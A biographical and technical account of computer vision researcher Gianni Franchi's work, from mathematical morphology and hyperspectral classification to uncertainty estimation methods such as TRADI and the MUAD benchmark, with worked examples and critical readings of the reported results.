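# Gianni Franchi: from mathematical morphology to uncertainty in deep vision

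## Career in outline and doctoral work in mathematical morphology, 2013 to 2016

Gianni Franchi is a French computer vision researcher whose main subject is uncertainty quantification, which means estimating how far a model's prediction can be trusted. Franchi turned to it in 2019, after a doctorate in mathematical morphology, a theory of image analysis that studies shapes. On a personal web page, Franchi describes the aim of the uncertainty work as models that "know when they don't know". That page and Franchi's CV give this outline:

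- 2010 to 2013: studies at École Centrale Marseille, with a final year in signal and image processing at Université Paul Cézanne
- 2013 to 2016: doctorate at Mines ParisTech, including three months at Oxford in 2015
- January to August 2018: postdoctoral researcher at the University of Siegen in Germany, and research scientist at CEA Tech, part of the French atomic energy commission (the CV has the same dates for both, so one entry may be wrong)
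- September 2018: deep learning engineer at the aerospace group Safran
- January 2019 to February 2020: postdoctoral researcher at Paris-Sud University
- from 2020: assistant professor at ENSTA Paris, an engineering school, in its U2IS laboratory
- by April 2026: research director at AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency, and professor at ENSTA Paris

### Confidence and uncertainty

A neural network classifier computes a score for each class in its training data, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual conversion, softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose a network with three classes, car, bus and cyclist, is given an image of a deer. If the scores are 8 for car, 2 for bus and 1 for cyclist, softmax gives "car" 99.7%. This figure only compares the three classes with one another, with no option for "none of these",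 and ordinary training does nothing to lower the scores for objects it never included. The deer is an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind of input that was not in the training data.

Uncertainty about the deer is epistemic. It comes from what the model has not learned, and training on pictures of deer would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data themselves, as when fog half hides a cyclist. More training data would not restore the detail missing from that picture.

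Calibration is the agreement between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Of 1,000 predictions made with 90% confidence, about 900 should be right. A network can meet that standard on familiar images and still fail badly on unfamiliar ones.

In a Bayesian neural network, the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, follow a probability distribution instead of each having a single fixed value. To make a prediction, one draws several sets of weights, runs the network with each and averages the answers. Wide disagreement between the answers is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods approximate it. Deep Ensembles, a simpler method, trains several networks from different random starts and averages their predictions. This works well, but five networks take about five times as much computation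 to train and run as one.

### Dilation, erosion and opening

Georges Matheron and Jean Serra founded mathematical morphology at the Paris school of mines in the 1960s, and Franchi's doctorate took place at the same school, in its Centre for Mathematical Morphology. Where many image filters compute weighted sums, morphology compares each point with its neighbourhood through maxima and minima. The standard definitions appear in an appendix to a paper by Franchi, Angulo and Sejdinović (2016), *Hyperspectral Image Classification with Support Vector Machines on Kernel Distribution Embeddings*. For an image $f$ and a plain symmetric window $B$, they come down to

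$$\delta_B(f)(x)=\max_{h\in B} f(x-h), \qquad \varepsilon_B(f)(x)=\min_{h\in B} f(x-h).$$

Dilation, $\delta_B$, replaces each value with the largest one in the window around it. Erosion, $\varepsilon_B$, takes the smallest. An opening is an erosion followed by a dilation. Here are all three on a signal of five values, with a window of three that uses only values inside the signal at the borders:

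| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Dilation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Erosion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At the second position the window holds 1, 3 and 2, so dilation gives 3 and erosion gives 1. At the last position the window holds only 0 and 4. The opening flattens the peaks of 3 and 4, which are narrower than the window, and keeps a low plateau three positions wide. A closing applies the two operations in the opposite order and fills dark gaps. On this signal it gives (3,3,3,3,4), removing the 0.

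Openings with larger and larger windows work like a set of sieves. The signal's five values add up to 10 and the opening's to 3, so 7 units of brightness were in structures too narrow for the window. A list of these losses for each window size is a pattern spectrum, and the sieving procedure is a granulometry. An area opening has no fixed window. It removes any bright region with fewer than a chosen number of pixels, whatever the region's shape, and so leaves the outlines of larger objects unchanged.

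### The problem of the thesis

Jesús Angulo directed the doctorate, which is listed on Franchi's CV as "Spatial machine learning applied to multivariate and multimodal images". A multivariate image has many values at each pixel, and multimodal images are taken of the same scene with different instruments. Most of the papers from these years concern hyperspectral images, which are multivariate images that record many narrow bands of wavelength, often a hundred or more, at each pixel. A later article by Franchi, Angulo and two co-authors, on sharpening X-ray maps with electron microscope pictures, appears to be part of the multimodal work.

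The list of values at one pixel is its spectrum. Materials reflect light differently, so the spectrum helps to identify what is on the ground, but it is often not enough. Two patches of the same crop can have different spectra because of shade or noise, and two different materials can have nearly the same spectrum. The pixel's surroundings provide more evidence. For example, a grey pixel inside a long thin strip is more likely to be road than roof. Franchi and colleagues complained that most methods concentrated on either spatial or spectral information, with no principled way to combine the two.

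Morphology takes account of a pixel's surroundings, but it is difficult to apply to spectra because taking a maximum requires an order, and no natural rule makes one list of 200 numbers "larger" than another. In a 2015 conference paper, Franchi and Angulo proposed an ordering based on the mixture of pure materials in each pixel. Another approach is to apply the operators to each band separately, as an ordinary grey image, and combine the results statistically. Velasco-Forero and Angulo had already worked along these lines in *Classification of hyperspectral images by tensor modeling and additive morphological decomposition* (2012). They split an image into layers by scale without losing information, then compressed the stack with a version of principal component analysis for arrays of more than two dimensions.

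### Morphological Principal Component Analysis

Principal component analysis, or PCA, is the standard way to shorten a spectrum. Take an image with $n$ pixels and $D$ bands, write $x_i$ for the spectrum of pixel $i$ and $m$ for the average spectrum, and compute the covariance matrix

$$V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-m)(x_i-m)^{\top}.$$

This is a $D \times D$ table in which each entry measures how much two bands vary together across the pixels. The eigenvectors of $V$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions along which the spectra vary most. Projecting each spectrum onto the first few of them reduces it from roughly one or two hundred values to perhaps ten. Neighbouring bands are usually so similar that little information is lost.

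But the sum over pixels doesn't depend on their order, so shuffling the pixels leaves $V$ unchanged. Ordinary PCA therefore uses no information about shape or position.

Franchi and Angulo added spatial information to principal component analysis by changing the covariance matrix and keeping the rest of the method. They presented a first version, *Comparative study on morphological principal component analysis of hyperspectral images*, at a workshop in Lausanne in June 2014. The full journal version, *Morphological Principal Component Analysis for Hyperspectral Image Analysis* (Franchi and Angulo, 2016), describes four ways to make this change to the matrix.

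The scale-space variant uses area openings and closings to split each band into layers, from small details to broad shapes, and the covariance then compares bands across the layers. The pattern spectrum variant replaces each band with its pattern spectrum, so two bands count as similar if their brightness falls on structures of similar sizes. The third variant uses a grey-scale distance function. It slices a band at successive brightness levels, measures how far each pixel lies from each slice, and combines the distances into a map in which every value depends on the shapes nearby. The covariance then compares these maps. The last variant combines a spatial and a spectral term in one matrix, with a weight β to set the balance. Franchi and Angulo point out that these variants take little computation because the central step is still computing a single covariance matrix.

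Franchi and Angulo judged the variants by six criteria. Some concern the image reconstructed from the compressed data, such as whether it is smooth where the original was smooth and whether it stays close to the original overall. The distance function variant did well on these. Its error for spatial sparsity, apparently scaled so that the worst method scores 100, was 88.3, 89 and 82.7 on three images, against 99.8, 97.7 and 91 for ordinary PCA.

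Classification is the criterion that matters most in practice. The two standard test images are Pavia, an aerial view of an Italian university campus, and Indian Pines, which shows farmland in Indiana. A kernel here is a function that measures how similar two pixels are. A classifier with a linear kernel can only draw flat boundaries between classes, while a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which falls off with the distance between two spectra, allows curved ones. The table gives the percentage of pixels that the classifier labelled correctly. The article numbers the variants in its results, presumably in the order it introduces them.

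| Covariance matrix | Pavia, linear | Pavia, RBF | Indian Pines, linear | Indian Pines, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 51.5 ± 0.9 | 84.9 ± 3.1 | 43.9 ± 3.6 | 75.2 ± 3.7 |
| Scale-space | 59.6 ± 2.2 | 85.8 ± 2.6 | 50.5 ± 3.8 | 79.6 ± 3.7 |
| Pattern spectrum | 57.0 ± 1.1 | 85.2 ± 2.1 | 41.5 ± 3.8 | 66.6 ± 4.6 |
| Distance function | 59.9 ± 2.5 | 86.0 ± 1.9 | 51.3 ± 3.2 | 79.1 ± 3.2 |
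| Spatial/spectral, β = 0.2 | 61.0 ± 1.7 | 85.2 ± 1.1 | 43.5 ± 3.3 | 75.1 ± 2.3 |
| Spatial/spectral, β = 0.5 | 59.9 ± 1.5 | 84.6 ± 1.0 | 43.1 ± 2.9 | 71.2 ± 2.6 |
| Spatial/spectral, β = 0.8 | 57.9 ± 3.0 | 84.7 ± 2.5 | 43.0 ± 2.2 | 69.7 ± 3.3 |

With a linear kernel on Pavia, every variant beats ordinary PCA, by up to 9.5 points. With an RBF kernel, the largest gain is 1.1 points, well within the error bars, probably because a classifier with curved boundaries can already separate most of what the new features help a linear classifier separate. In practice, anyone would choose the RBF kernel, which reaches about 85%, so the choice of covariance matrix hardly matters on Pavia.

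The gain is less clear on Indian Pines, where the scale-space variant raises the RBF result from 75.2% to 79.6% but the two ranges overlap. The drop to 66.6% with the pattern spectrum is better supported, since those ranges do not quite meet. The drop may occur because a pattern spectrum records the sizes of structures but not their locations, so two bands that highlight different fields of similar size would look alike. The mixed variant with β = 0.2 has the best linear result on Pavia but brings no improvement on Indian Pines. Only the scale-space and distance function variants outperform ordinary PCA in all four columns.

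### Pixels as distributions

In all these variants, the morphology acts on whole bands, and each pixel still enters the classifier as one short list of numbers. From August to November 2015, Franchi visited the statistician Dino Sejdinović at Oxford. The paper that came out of their collaboration uses a square patch around each pixel, $s$ pixels wide. It treats the spectra in the patch as a random sample from an unknown probability distribution and classifies the pixel by that distribution.

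In 2012, Krikamol Muandet and colleagues had already extended the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, to classify distributions in *Learning from Distributions via Support Measure Machines*. Earlier work on aerial and satellite images had used distributions to predict one averaged quantity, such as aerosol concentration, for a whole area, whereas Franchi and colleagues wanted to label every pixel.

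The method needs a way to compare two distributions, and a kernel supplies one. A kernel $k(x,y)$ implicitly maps each spectrum to a point in a space with very many dimensions, often infinitely many, where the inner product of two points equals $k$. The kernel embedding of a distribution is the average of the points that its samples map to. For one patch with spectra $a_1,\dots,a_p$ and another with spectra $b_1,\dots,b_q$, the inner product of the two averages is

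$$\frac{1}{pq}\sum_{u=1}^{p}\sum_{v=1}^{q}k(a_u,b_v),$$

or, in words, the average similarity over all pairs with one spectrum from each patch. An average sounds like a crude summary of a distribution. In the space of an RBF kernel it is a complete one, because no two different distributions share the same embedding. The spread of the values in a patch, and any lopsidedness, count as well as their mean.

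Direct computation would be slow, because comparing two patches 15 pixels wide, with 225 spectra each, takes 50,625 kernel evaluations. Franchi and colleagues therefore used random Fourier features, an existing approximation method. They drew $N$ random vectors $\omega_j$ and replaced each spectrum $x$ with the $2N$ numbers $\cos(\omega_j^{\top}x)$ and $\sin(\omega_j^{\top}x)$, suitably scaled. The ordinary inner product of two such lists approximates the RBF kernel. Averaging the lists over a patch gives one list of fixed length per pixel, which a standard support vector machine can take as input. A second version adds terms for position and brightness to reduce the effect of a few stray pixels on the average.

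On Indian Pines they trained with only five pixels for each of the 16 classes, and repeated the random draw 20 times. A linear kernel on the spectrum alone reached 54.6%, and an RBF kernel did no better. The plain distribution method reached 70.2% with patches 20 pixels wide, and the weighted version 77.9% with patches of only 7. On Pavia, where the training set had 3,921 pixels, the linear kernel's 73.2% rose to 96.4% with the weighted version. (The accuracies do not line up with those for Morphological PCA, since the linear baselines alone differ by 10 points on one image and more than 20 on the other.)

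With the plain method on Pavia, accuracy rose from 90.0% with patches 3 pixels wide to 93.9% at 15 pixels, then fell to 87.5% at 20. The paper's theoretical bound on the method's extra error fits this pattern. Some terms in the bound shrink as the number of samples grows, which is how Franchi and colleagues explain the benefit of larger patches. Another term depends on how much the spectra vary around their mean, and more samples do not reduce it. A pixel in the Pavia image covers 1.3 metres, so a 20-pixel patch spans 26 metres, enough to include a roof and the street next to it.

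The results for the largest patches on Indian Pines warrant caution. The image has 145 × 145 pixels, or 21,025. Eighty training patches of 20 × 20 contain 32,000 pixels, counting overlaps, so they can cover much of the image, including test pixels. The classifier then trains on the values of those test pixels, though not their labels, which it could not do with a new image. This is less of a concern for the best result, because its 80 patches of 7 × 7 cover at most 3,920 pixels.

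The comparison with older morphological features is also closer than the baselines suggest. A morphological profile lists the values a pixel takes under a series of openings and closings of growing size, and remote sensing researchers had used such profiles for over a decade. Profiles alone gave 62.9% on Indian Pines, far below the weighted distribution method, but 97.1% on Pavia, slightly above it. Franchi and colleagues also multiplied the two kernels together, so that two pixels count as similar only if both their profiles and their patches are similar. The paper reports 73.0% for this product on Indian Pines, but every figure in that row is identical to the one for the weighted method with patches of 15, which looks like a copying error. On Pavia the product reached 97.4%, but its lead over profiles alone is smaller than the 0.6 margin of error.

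## Postdoctoral research and the first work on uncertainty, 2016 to early 2020

After the doctorate, Franchi joined Andreas Kolb's group at the University of Siegen and began to work with deep networks. Franchi's CV lists this post with the same 2018 dates as the one at CEA Tech, but the speaker note for the University of Trento's seminar *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* has October 2016 to December 2017. The note is probably right, since its dates fill a gap of more than a year in the CV and leave 2018 free for CEA. Franchi and Kolb also had a paper at a winter conference in 2018, which suggests they were already working together in 2017.

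The CV lists no project at CEA or at Safran's research centre. Nacim Belkhir, who worked at the Safran centre, later became a regular co-author of Franchi's.

### Deep kriging

Kriging is a method from geostatistics for estimating a quantity at a place where nobody has measured it, such as the ore content of rock between two boreholes. The estimate is a weighted average of known values, with weights that add up to 1 and minimize the expected squared error. To find the weights, one fits a curve that describes how similar two values tend to be at a given distance, then solves a system of linear equations. Georges Matheron, who co-founded mathematical morphology, also developed the theory of kriging, so Franchi may well have come across it at Mines ParisTech.

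Franchi, Yao and Kolb (2018), in *Supervised Deep Kriging for Single-Image Super-Resolution*, used it to turn a small image into a larger, sharper one. (Angela Yao was then at the University of Bonn.) They enlarged the image, which leaves it blurred, and computed each pixel of the sharp version as

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{49} w_k(x)\,\tilde f(x_k), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{49} w_k(x)=1,$$

where $\tilde f$ is the blurred image and $x_1,\dots,x_{49}$ are the pixels in a 7 × 7 window around $x$. A network with 20 convolutional layers, which slide small weighted-sum filters across the image, supplies the 49 weights for each pixel and so replaces the linear equations. Most other networks for this task output the pixel values directly.

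On the standard test set Set 5, with images enlarged by a factor of three, the method scored 33.94 on a measure of closeness to the true image, where higher is better. Ordinary interpolation scored 30.39 and classical kriging 31.72. The best competing network scored 34.04 with more than twice as many layers.

The kriging formula also gives a variance for every pixel. Franchi and colleagues complained that the outputs of most deep networks "give no indication of model uncertainty", a serious fault in microscopy or medical imaging. Their variance is

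$$V(x)=\sum_{k}\sum_{l} w_k(x)\,w_l(x)\,C(\lVert x_k-x_l\rVert),$$

where $C$ is the covariance of two pixels at that distance, estimated from the image itself. Take a window of only two pixels, each with variance 1, and a covariance of 0.5 between them. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a variance of 0.75, while weights of 1.5 and −0.5, which exaggerate the difference between the pixels, give 1.75.

On Set 5, 91.9% of the pixel values fell within three standard deviations of the estimate. For normally distributed errors the figure would be 99.7%, so the variances were too small for many pixels. The formula also assumes that the network's weights are correct. If an unfamiliar image causes the network to produce bad weights, $V(x)$ doesn't account for the error, so the method misses much of the epistemic uncertainty.

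### Trainable dilation and erosion

A second project brought morphology into deep networks. A convolution and a dilation have much the same form:

$$\text{convolution: } \sum_{h} w(h)\,f(x-h), \qquad \text{dilation: } \max_{h}\,\bigl[f(x-h)+b(h)\bigr].$$

The plain dilation in the doctoral work has $b=0$ everywhere in the window. In a trainable layer, the network learns the values of $b$ as weights. Suppose the window holds the values 1, 3 and 2. With $b=(0,0,0)$, the dilation gives 3. With $b=(0,-2,0)$, the three sums are 1, 1 and 2, so the output is 2 and the layer has learned to discount a bright centre. Erosion works the same way, except that it subtracts the weights and takes the minimum.

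Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. In a dilation, only the position that supplies the maximum has any effect, so in the first case above only the middle value of $b$ gets a correction. This makes such layers hard to train. *Training morphological neural networks with gradient descent* (2024) also points out that a chain of erosion layers can do no more than a single erosion layer, because a minimum of minimums is itself a minimum. Designers therefore mix erosions with dilations or convolutions.

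In *Deep morphological networks*, published in June 2020, Franchi, Fehri and Yao combined morphological layers with convolutions. They report better results than competing methods in detecting object boundaries, using 0.01% as many parameters. *Learning Deep Morphological Networks with Neural Architecture Search* (Hu, Belkhir and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up that Franchi and Angulo co-wrote, reports that the layers needed special care in training, including a cap on the size of the corrections.

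The follow-up used a more stable substitute, the "pseudo dilation". A convolution first produces several values for each pixel, then the layer arranges them in a small square and keeps the largest. In the paper's illustration, the first pixel has four values, 12, 13, 14 and 5, so the output is 14. The paper's formula uses a convolution one pixel wide, so all four values come from the same pixel and the layer does not compare neighbouring pixels. The resemblance to classical dilation is therefore loose, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the layer lacks some of dilation's basic properties.

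Hu and colleagues used a search program to place the new layers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the pseudo dilation cut the error from 2.93% to 2.65%. The figure is an average of three runs, with no spread given. Pseudo erosion raised the error to 3.20%, which they attributed to the minimum selecting the less noticeable parts of an image. In edge detection, the dilation made results slightly worse, so the benefit depends on both the operator and the task.

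### Tracking crowds at Paris-Sud

In January 2019 Franchi moved to SATIE, a laboratory at Paris-Sud University. His supervisors were Emanuel Aldea at SATIE, Séverine Dubuisson at the computer science laboratory LIS in Marseille, and Isabelle Bloch at LTCI, the laboratory of the engineering school Télécom Paris. Aldea coordinated MOHICANS, a project that received 223,346 euros from the French research agency ANR. According to ANR's project summary, *Towards Modelling High-density Crowds for Assisting Planning and Safety*, the project aimed to track thousands of pedestrians at once, in part to prevent deaths at large gatherings. The main difficulty was "the uncertainty of data association", meaning doubt about which head in one video frame matches which head in the next.

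The group first looked for a way to measure how hard a crowd is to track. In *Crowd Behavior Characterization for Scene Tracking* (2019), Franchi, Aldea and colleagues used entropy, a measure of disorder that is low when everyone moves alike. Earlier work had computed entropy over the whole crowd, which gives two groups walking in opposite directions much the same score whether they are far apart or passing through each other. Franchi and colleagues instead computed it among each person's nearest neighbours and averaged the results. In simulations with 200 people, the global measure rose only from 1.54 for separate groups to 1.63 for intersecting ones, while the local measure rose from 0.77 to 1.40.

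For the tracking itself, Franchi, Aldea and colleagues, in *Tracking Hundreds of People in Densely Crowded Scenes with Particle Filtering* (2020), kept 150 guesses, called particles, about where each person might be. At every frame their program did the following:

1. It moved each person's estimated position according to the optical flow, an estimate of the motion between two frames, and scattered new particles around it.
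2. It gave more weight to particles where the image resembled the person's earlier appearance and where the distances to neighbours had changed little.
3. It took the weighted average as the person's position, then corrected it with the output of a network that detects heads.

Optical flow is unreliable when people repeatedly block one another from view, so Franchi and colleagues used another small network to correct it. No labelled data existed to train this network, and labelling would have cost too much, so they trained it on the particle filter's results from the first few frames, when the filter is most reliable.

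They tested the system on 620 hand-marked trajectories from the pilgrimage at Mecca. Optical flow alone had a tracking accuracy of 39%, and an earlier tracker by Idrees, Warner and Shah had 78%. The particle filter reached 73%, or 78% with the rule about neighbours, and the correction network raised this to 84%. The 84% is the best result from five training settings compared on the same video, and the others ranged from 78% to 83%.

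### TRADI

By the end of 2019 the four had moved from tracking people to tracking the weights of a neural network. The crowd project funded this work, which they did with Andrei Bursuc of valeo.ai, the AI laboratory of the car parts maker Valeo. It first appears in Franchi's list of publications as a 2019 report from Bloch's laboratory, and it was presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2020.

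Training a neural network normally keeps only the last value of each weight and discards the earlier ones. In *TRADI*, Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues (2019) proposed using the earlier values as well to estimate a probability distribution for the weights, which would give an approximate Bayesian neural network from a single training run. They assumed that each weight follows a normal distribution and tracked its mean and variance with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for following a changing quantity through noisy measurements, such as an aircraft's position on radar.

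At each training step, the filter predicts the mean $\mu$ and then corrects the prediction:

$$\mu^{-}=\mu_{\text{old}}-\eta g, \qquad Q=\frac{P^{-}}{P^{-}+R}, \qquad \mu=(1-Q)\,\mu^{-}+Q\,\omega, \qquad P=(1-Q)\,P^{-}.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient used to update the weight, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The observation $\omega$ is the weight's actual value after the step. $P^{-}$ and $P$ are the filter's error variances for the mean before and after the correction, $R$ is the noise variance of the observation, and the gain $Q$ determines how much the observation counts relative to the prediction.

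Suppose the predicted mean is 0.50 with variance 0.04, and the observed weight is 0.60 with noise variance 0.04. The gain is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.5. The new mean is halfway between the two values, at 0.55, and the variance falls to 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. This 0.02 is the uncertainty in the estimated mean. A second filter tracks the variance of the weight itself, which is used later for sampling.

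Under plain gradient descent, these formulas imply that the tracked mean ends up almost equal to the ordinary trained weight, which Franchi and colleagues do not discuss. The weight and the predicted mean both move by $-\eta g$, so the gap between them changes only through the correction, which multiplies it by $1-Q$. With a gain of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 shrinks to less than 0.0001 in ten steps. Nearly everything that TRADI adds therefore comes from the variance, which depends mainly on the size of recent training steps.

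Weights also vary together, but a table with an entry for every pair would be far too large for a network with millions of weights. TRADI treats weights in different layers as independent. Within a layer, it treats two weights as more strongly correlated the closer their values are, according to an RBF kernel. This assumption is convenient but has little justification, since two weights can have the same value and quite different roles. To avoid computing the full table, Franchi and colleagues used random Fourier features, the approximation from Franchi's 2016 paper with Sejdinović, with only ten random projections.

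At test time, TRADI works like any other Bayesian neural network, typically with 20 sampled sets of weights:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}p(y\mid x,\tilde\omega_j),$$

where $\tilde\omega_j$ is the $j$-th set of sampled weights. TRADI therefore saves computation in training but not in use, where it still has to run 20 networks.

TRADI was compared mainly with Deep Ensembles and MC Dropout, which switches off random neurons at test time and averages several runs. In nine small regression tasks, where the network predicts a number such as a house price, TRADI always had the lowest average error or tied for it. Franchi and colleagues say that it also beat both methods on negative log-likelihood, a score that penalizes wrong predictions more when the stated uncertainty is small, but their own figures show Deep Ensembles doing better on four of the nine tasks. They also suggest that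 part of TRADI's advantage came from training in two stages, which is unrelated to tracking weights.

TRADI classified 98.63% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, compared with 98.88% for Deep Ensembles and 98.19% for MC Dropout. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was level with MC Dropout's. SWAG, a method by Wesley Maddox and colleagues that also fits a distribution to weights collected during training, was more accurate than TRADI on both datasets, with 96.41% against 95.29% on CIFAR-10.

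The tests with out-of-distribution inputs matter most for TRADI's purpose. In one, a network trained on digits also received pictures of letters. The others used semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, on street scenes containing objects it had not been trained to recognise. For the CamVid test, Franchi and colleagues removed the labels for pedestrians, bicycles and cars from the training images. In the table, AUC is the chance, in per cent, that a random unfamiliar item gets a lower confidence than a random familiar one. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The single network's confidence is its highest softmax score.

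| Test | Method | AUC | Calibration error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and letters | Single network | 94.0 | 0.305 | 2 min |
| | Deep Ensembles | 97.2 | 0.462 | 31 min |
| | TRADI | 96.7 | 0.407 | 2 min |
| CamVid | Single network | 75.4 | 0.146 | 30 min |
| | Deep Ensembles | 79.7 | 0.112 | 5 h |
| | TRADI | 79.3 | 0.110 | 41 min |
| StreetHazards | Single network | 88.7 | 0.055 | 13 h 14 min |
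| | Deep Ensembles | 90.0 | 0.051 | 132 h 19 min |
| | TRADI | 89.2 | 0.049 | 15 h 36 min |
| BDD Anomaly | Single network | 86.0 | 0.159 | 18 h 8 min |
| | Deep Ensembles | 87.0 | 0.170 | 189 h 40 min |
| | TRADI | 86.1 | 0.157 | 21 h 48 min |

Deep Ensembles has the best AUC in all four tests. TRADI comes close on the digits and on CamVid with a small fraction of the training time, but on BDD Anomaly it gains only 0.1 points over a single network. TRADI has the lowest calibration error on each of the three street datasets, but only by 0.002, and the results have no error bars. On the digits, the single network is better calibrated than either method. TRADI saves training time, but how much depends on the size of the ensemble. With five networks instead of ten, Deep Ensembles would have taken about half as long to train on the street scenes.

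Franchi and colleagues also tested whether the tracking was necessary by adding random noise to the weights of a trained network and averaging the results. This gave an AUC of 94.8 on the digits and 76.2 on CamVid, both worse than TRADI, and 86.0 on BDD Anomaly, about the same as TRADI. On StreetHazards the AUC fell to 57.1, far below that of the single network, which suggests that the noise was too strong there and makes the comparison less useful.

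TRADI's assumption that a network's weights are normally distributed is doubtful. Franchi and colleagues argue that the weights start out normally distributed and should stay roughly so, because training changes them through many small random steps. But those steps depend on one another, and training can end in many different places. TRADI follows a single training run and describes the weights near its endpoint, while the members of a deep ensemble can reach different endpoints. That may be why Deep Ensembles kept its lead in detecting unfamiliar inputs.

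### Why Franchi turned to uncertainty

Franchi's CV and web page give no reason for the change of subject, and neither does ENSTA Paris's 2023 interview, *The unreasonable certainty of neural networks*. The opening of *TRADI* explains why the problem matters (overconfident networks are "likely to fail silently" when they meet something new) but not how Franchi came to it.

The earlier papers suggest a gradual move towards uncertainty. A year before TRADI, the deep kriging paper criticised networks for giving no measure of their uncertainty, although the idea may have been Yao's or Kolb's. The Oxford work treated pixels as samples from a distribution and supplied the random features that TRADI reused. The crowd-tracking work is more closely linked to TRADI. It used a particle filter and TRADI used a Kalman filter, both of which predict a hidden state and correct it with each new observation.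 The same four people worked on both projects, with the same grant.

Bursuc may have influenced the choice of application. In 2018 Franchi's examples of where confidence matters were microscopy and medical imaging, but three of *TRADI*'s four out-of-distribution tests use street scenes, an obvious interest for Bursuc's laboratory, which is owned by a car parts maker. *TRADI* also describes a renewed interest in the uncertainty of deep networks, so a newcomer in 2019 would have needed no special reason to work on it.

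## Research, teaching and public views at ENSTA Paris, 2020 to 2024

At ENSTA Paris, Franchi worked in U2IS, the school's computer science and robotics laboratory. Franchi's CV lists 40 hours of teaching in 2019–2020, 150 the following year and 207 in each of the next two, at first in computer vision and image processing and later also in machine learning. From 2021 Franchi also ran the school's GPU cluster for a year and shared responsibility for a master's programme in AI with Télécom Paris.

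Emanuel Aldea, who had supervised Franchi's postdoctoral work at Paris-Sud, now supervised doctoral students with him. They shared the supervision of Xuanlong Yu equally from 2020 to 2023. Yu worked on uncertainty in regression, for example in estimating the distance to every point in a picture. The abstract in ENS Paris-Saclay's *Soutenance de thèse de Xuanlong YU* (2023) describes a small second network that predicts the main network's errors without changing that network. Olivier Laurent began a doctorate in 2022, with Franchi, Aldea and Adrien Chan Hon Tong each taking about a third of the supervision. Laurent was a joint first author of the papers on both main methods described below.

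### Driving scenes with Valeo's laboratory

Andrei Bursuc of valeo.ai co-wrote about ten papers with Franchi in these years. Some proposed new ways to estimate uncertainty, including two that followed TRADI in 2020. *One Versus all for deep Neural Network Incertitude (OVNNI) quantification* uses classifiers that separate one class from all the others. *Encoding the latent posterior of Bayesian Neural Networks for uncertainty quantification* attaches a small compressing network to each layer to make Bayesian training more stable. Other papers dealt with the segmentation of street scenes and ways to test it.

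Uncertainty estimates are difficult to test because a photograph comes with no correct value for how uncertain a network should be. *MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) instead controls the causes of uncertainty. It contains 10,413 synthetic street scenes, produced with an engine that simulates light, the camera sensor and individual raindrops. The 3,420 training images and 492 validation images have normal weather and leave out nine kinds of object, including bicycles, trains, deer, cows and rubbish bags. The 6,501 test images form seven sets. Two have neither bad weather nor unfamiliar objects, and the other five add bad weather (fog, rain or snow, at two strengths), unfamiliar objects, or both.

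The design treats bad weather as a source of aleatoric uncertainty and unfamiliar objects as a source of epistemic uncertainty. But snow causes both kinds, because it hides detail and the networks never saw it in training. Adding snowy images to the training set would reduce the epistemic part. In a later tutorial, *Torch-Uncertainty Overview*, Franchi, Lafage and colleagues (2025) accept that this kind of shift from the training data can count as aleatoric, epistemic or both.

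The table gives results for two segmentation networks. Overlap measures, in per cent, how well the predicted regions match the true ones. AUC and calibration error mean the same as in the TRADI results.

| Network | Method | Overlap, severe weather | Calibration error, normal | Calibration error, severe | AUC, normal | AUC, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | Single network | 22.5 | 0.014 | 0.457 | 86.2 | 60.2 |
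| | MC Dropout | 27.7 | 0.017 | 0.385 | 84.4 | 68.6 |
| | Deep Ensembles | 23.9 | 0.013 | 0.450 | 87.1 | 61.0 |
| SegFormer-B0 | Single network | 30.0 | 0.014 | 0.240 | 85.8 | 65.6 |
| | MC Dropout | 26.6 | 0.012 | 0.159 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| | Deep Ensembles | 31.7 | 0.012 | 0.317 | 88.4 | 59.4 |

In normal weather, Deep Ensembles comes first or ties for first on both measures. In severe weather, it barely improves DeepLabv3+'s calibration and makes SegFormer's worse than a single network's, probably because all the members learned from the same fair-weather images and make similar mistakes. With SegFormer in severe weather, the ensemble is the most accurate method but the worst calibrated, while MC Dropout is the least accurate but the best calibrated. The paper's main finding is that the best method for the task may not be the best at coping with a given source of uncertainty.

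Synthetic images are a poor substitute for real ones in training. A network trained on MUAD had an overlap of 16.7% on Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs, compared with 76.8% for one trained on Cityscapes. Adjusting the colours of the synthetic images raised the overlap to 32.1%. This gap matters less for a benchmark, which only has to rank methods in the right order, and Franchi and colleagues found a ranking similar to MUAD's in earlier work on real images.

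### The car, the dog and the wild boar

In 2023 Franchi explained the problem to a wider audience in an interview with ENSTA Paris. He gave the example of a network that has learned to recognise cats, dogs and birds. Given a picture of a car, he said, the network will probably treat it as "a new type of dog, with round legs", because dogs vary more in shape than the other animals. It will then answer "dog" with 90% confidence.

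The 90% is an illustration, and Franchi did not name a network or an experiment. A comparable measurement comes from a ResNet-50 that his group trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers. Its AUC was 91.9, so in about 8% of random pairs of a house number and a CIFAR-10 image, it was more confident about the house number.

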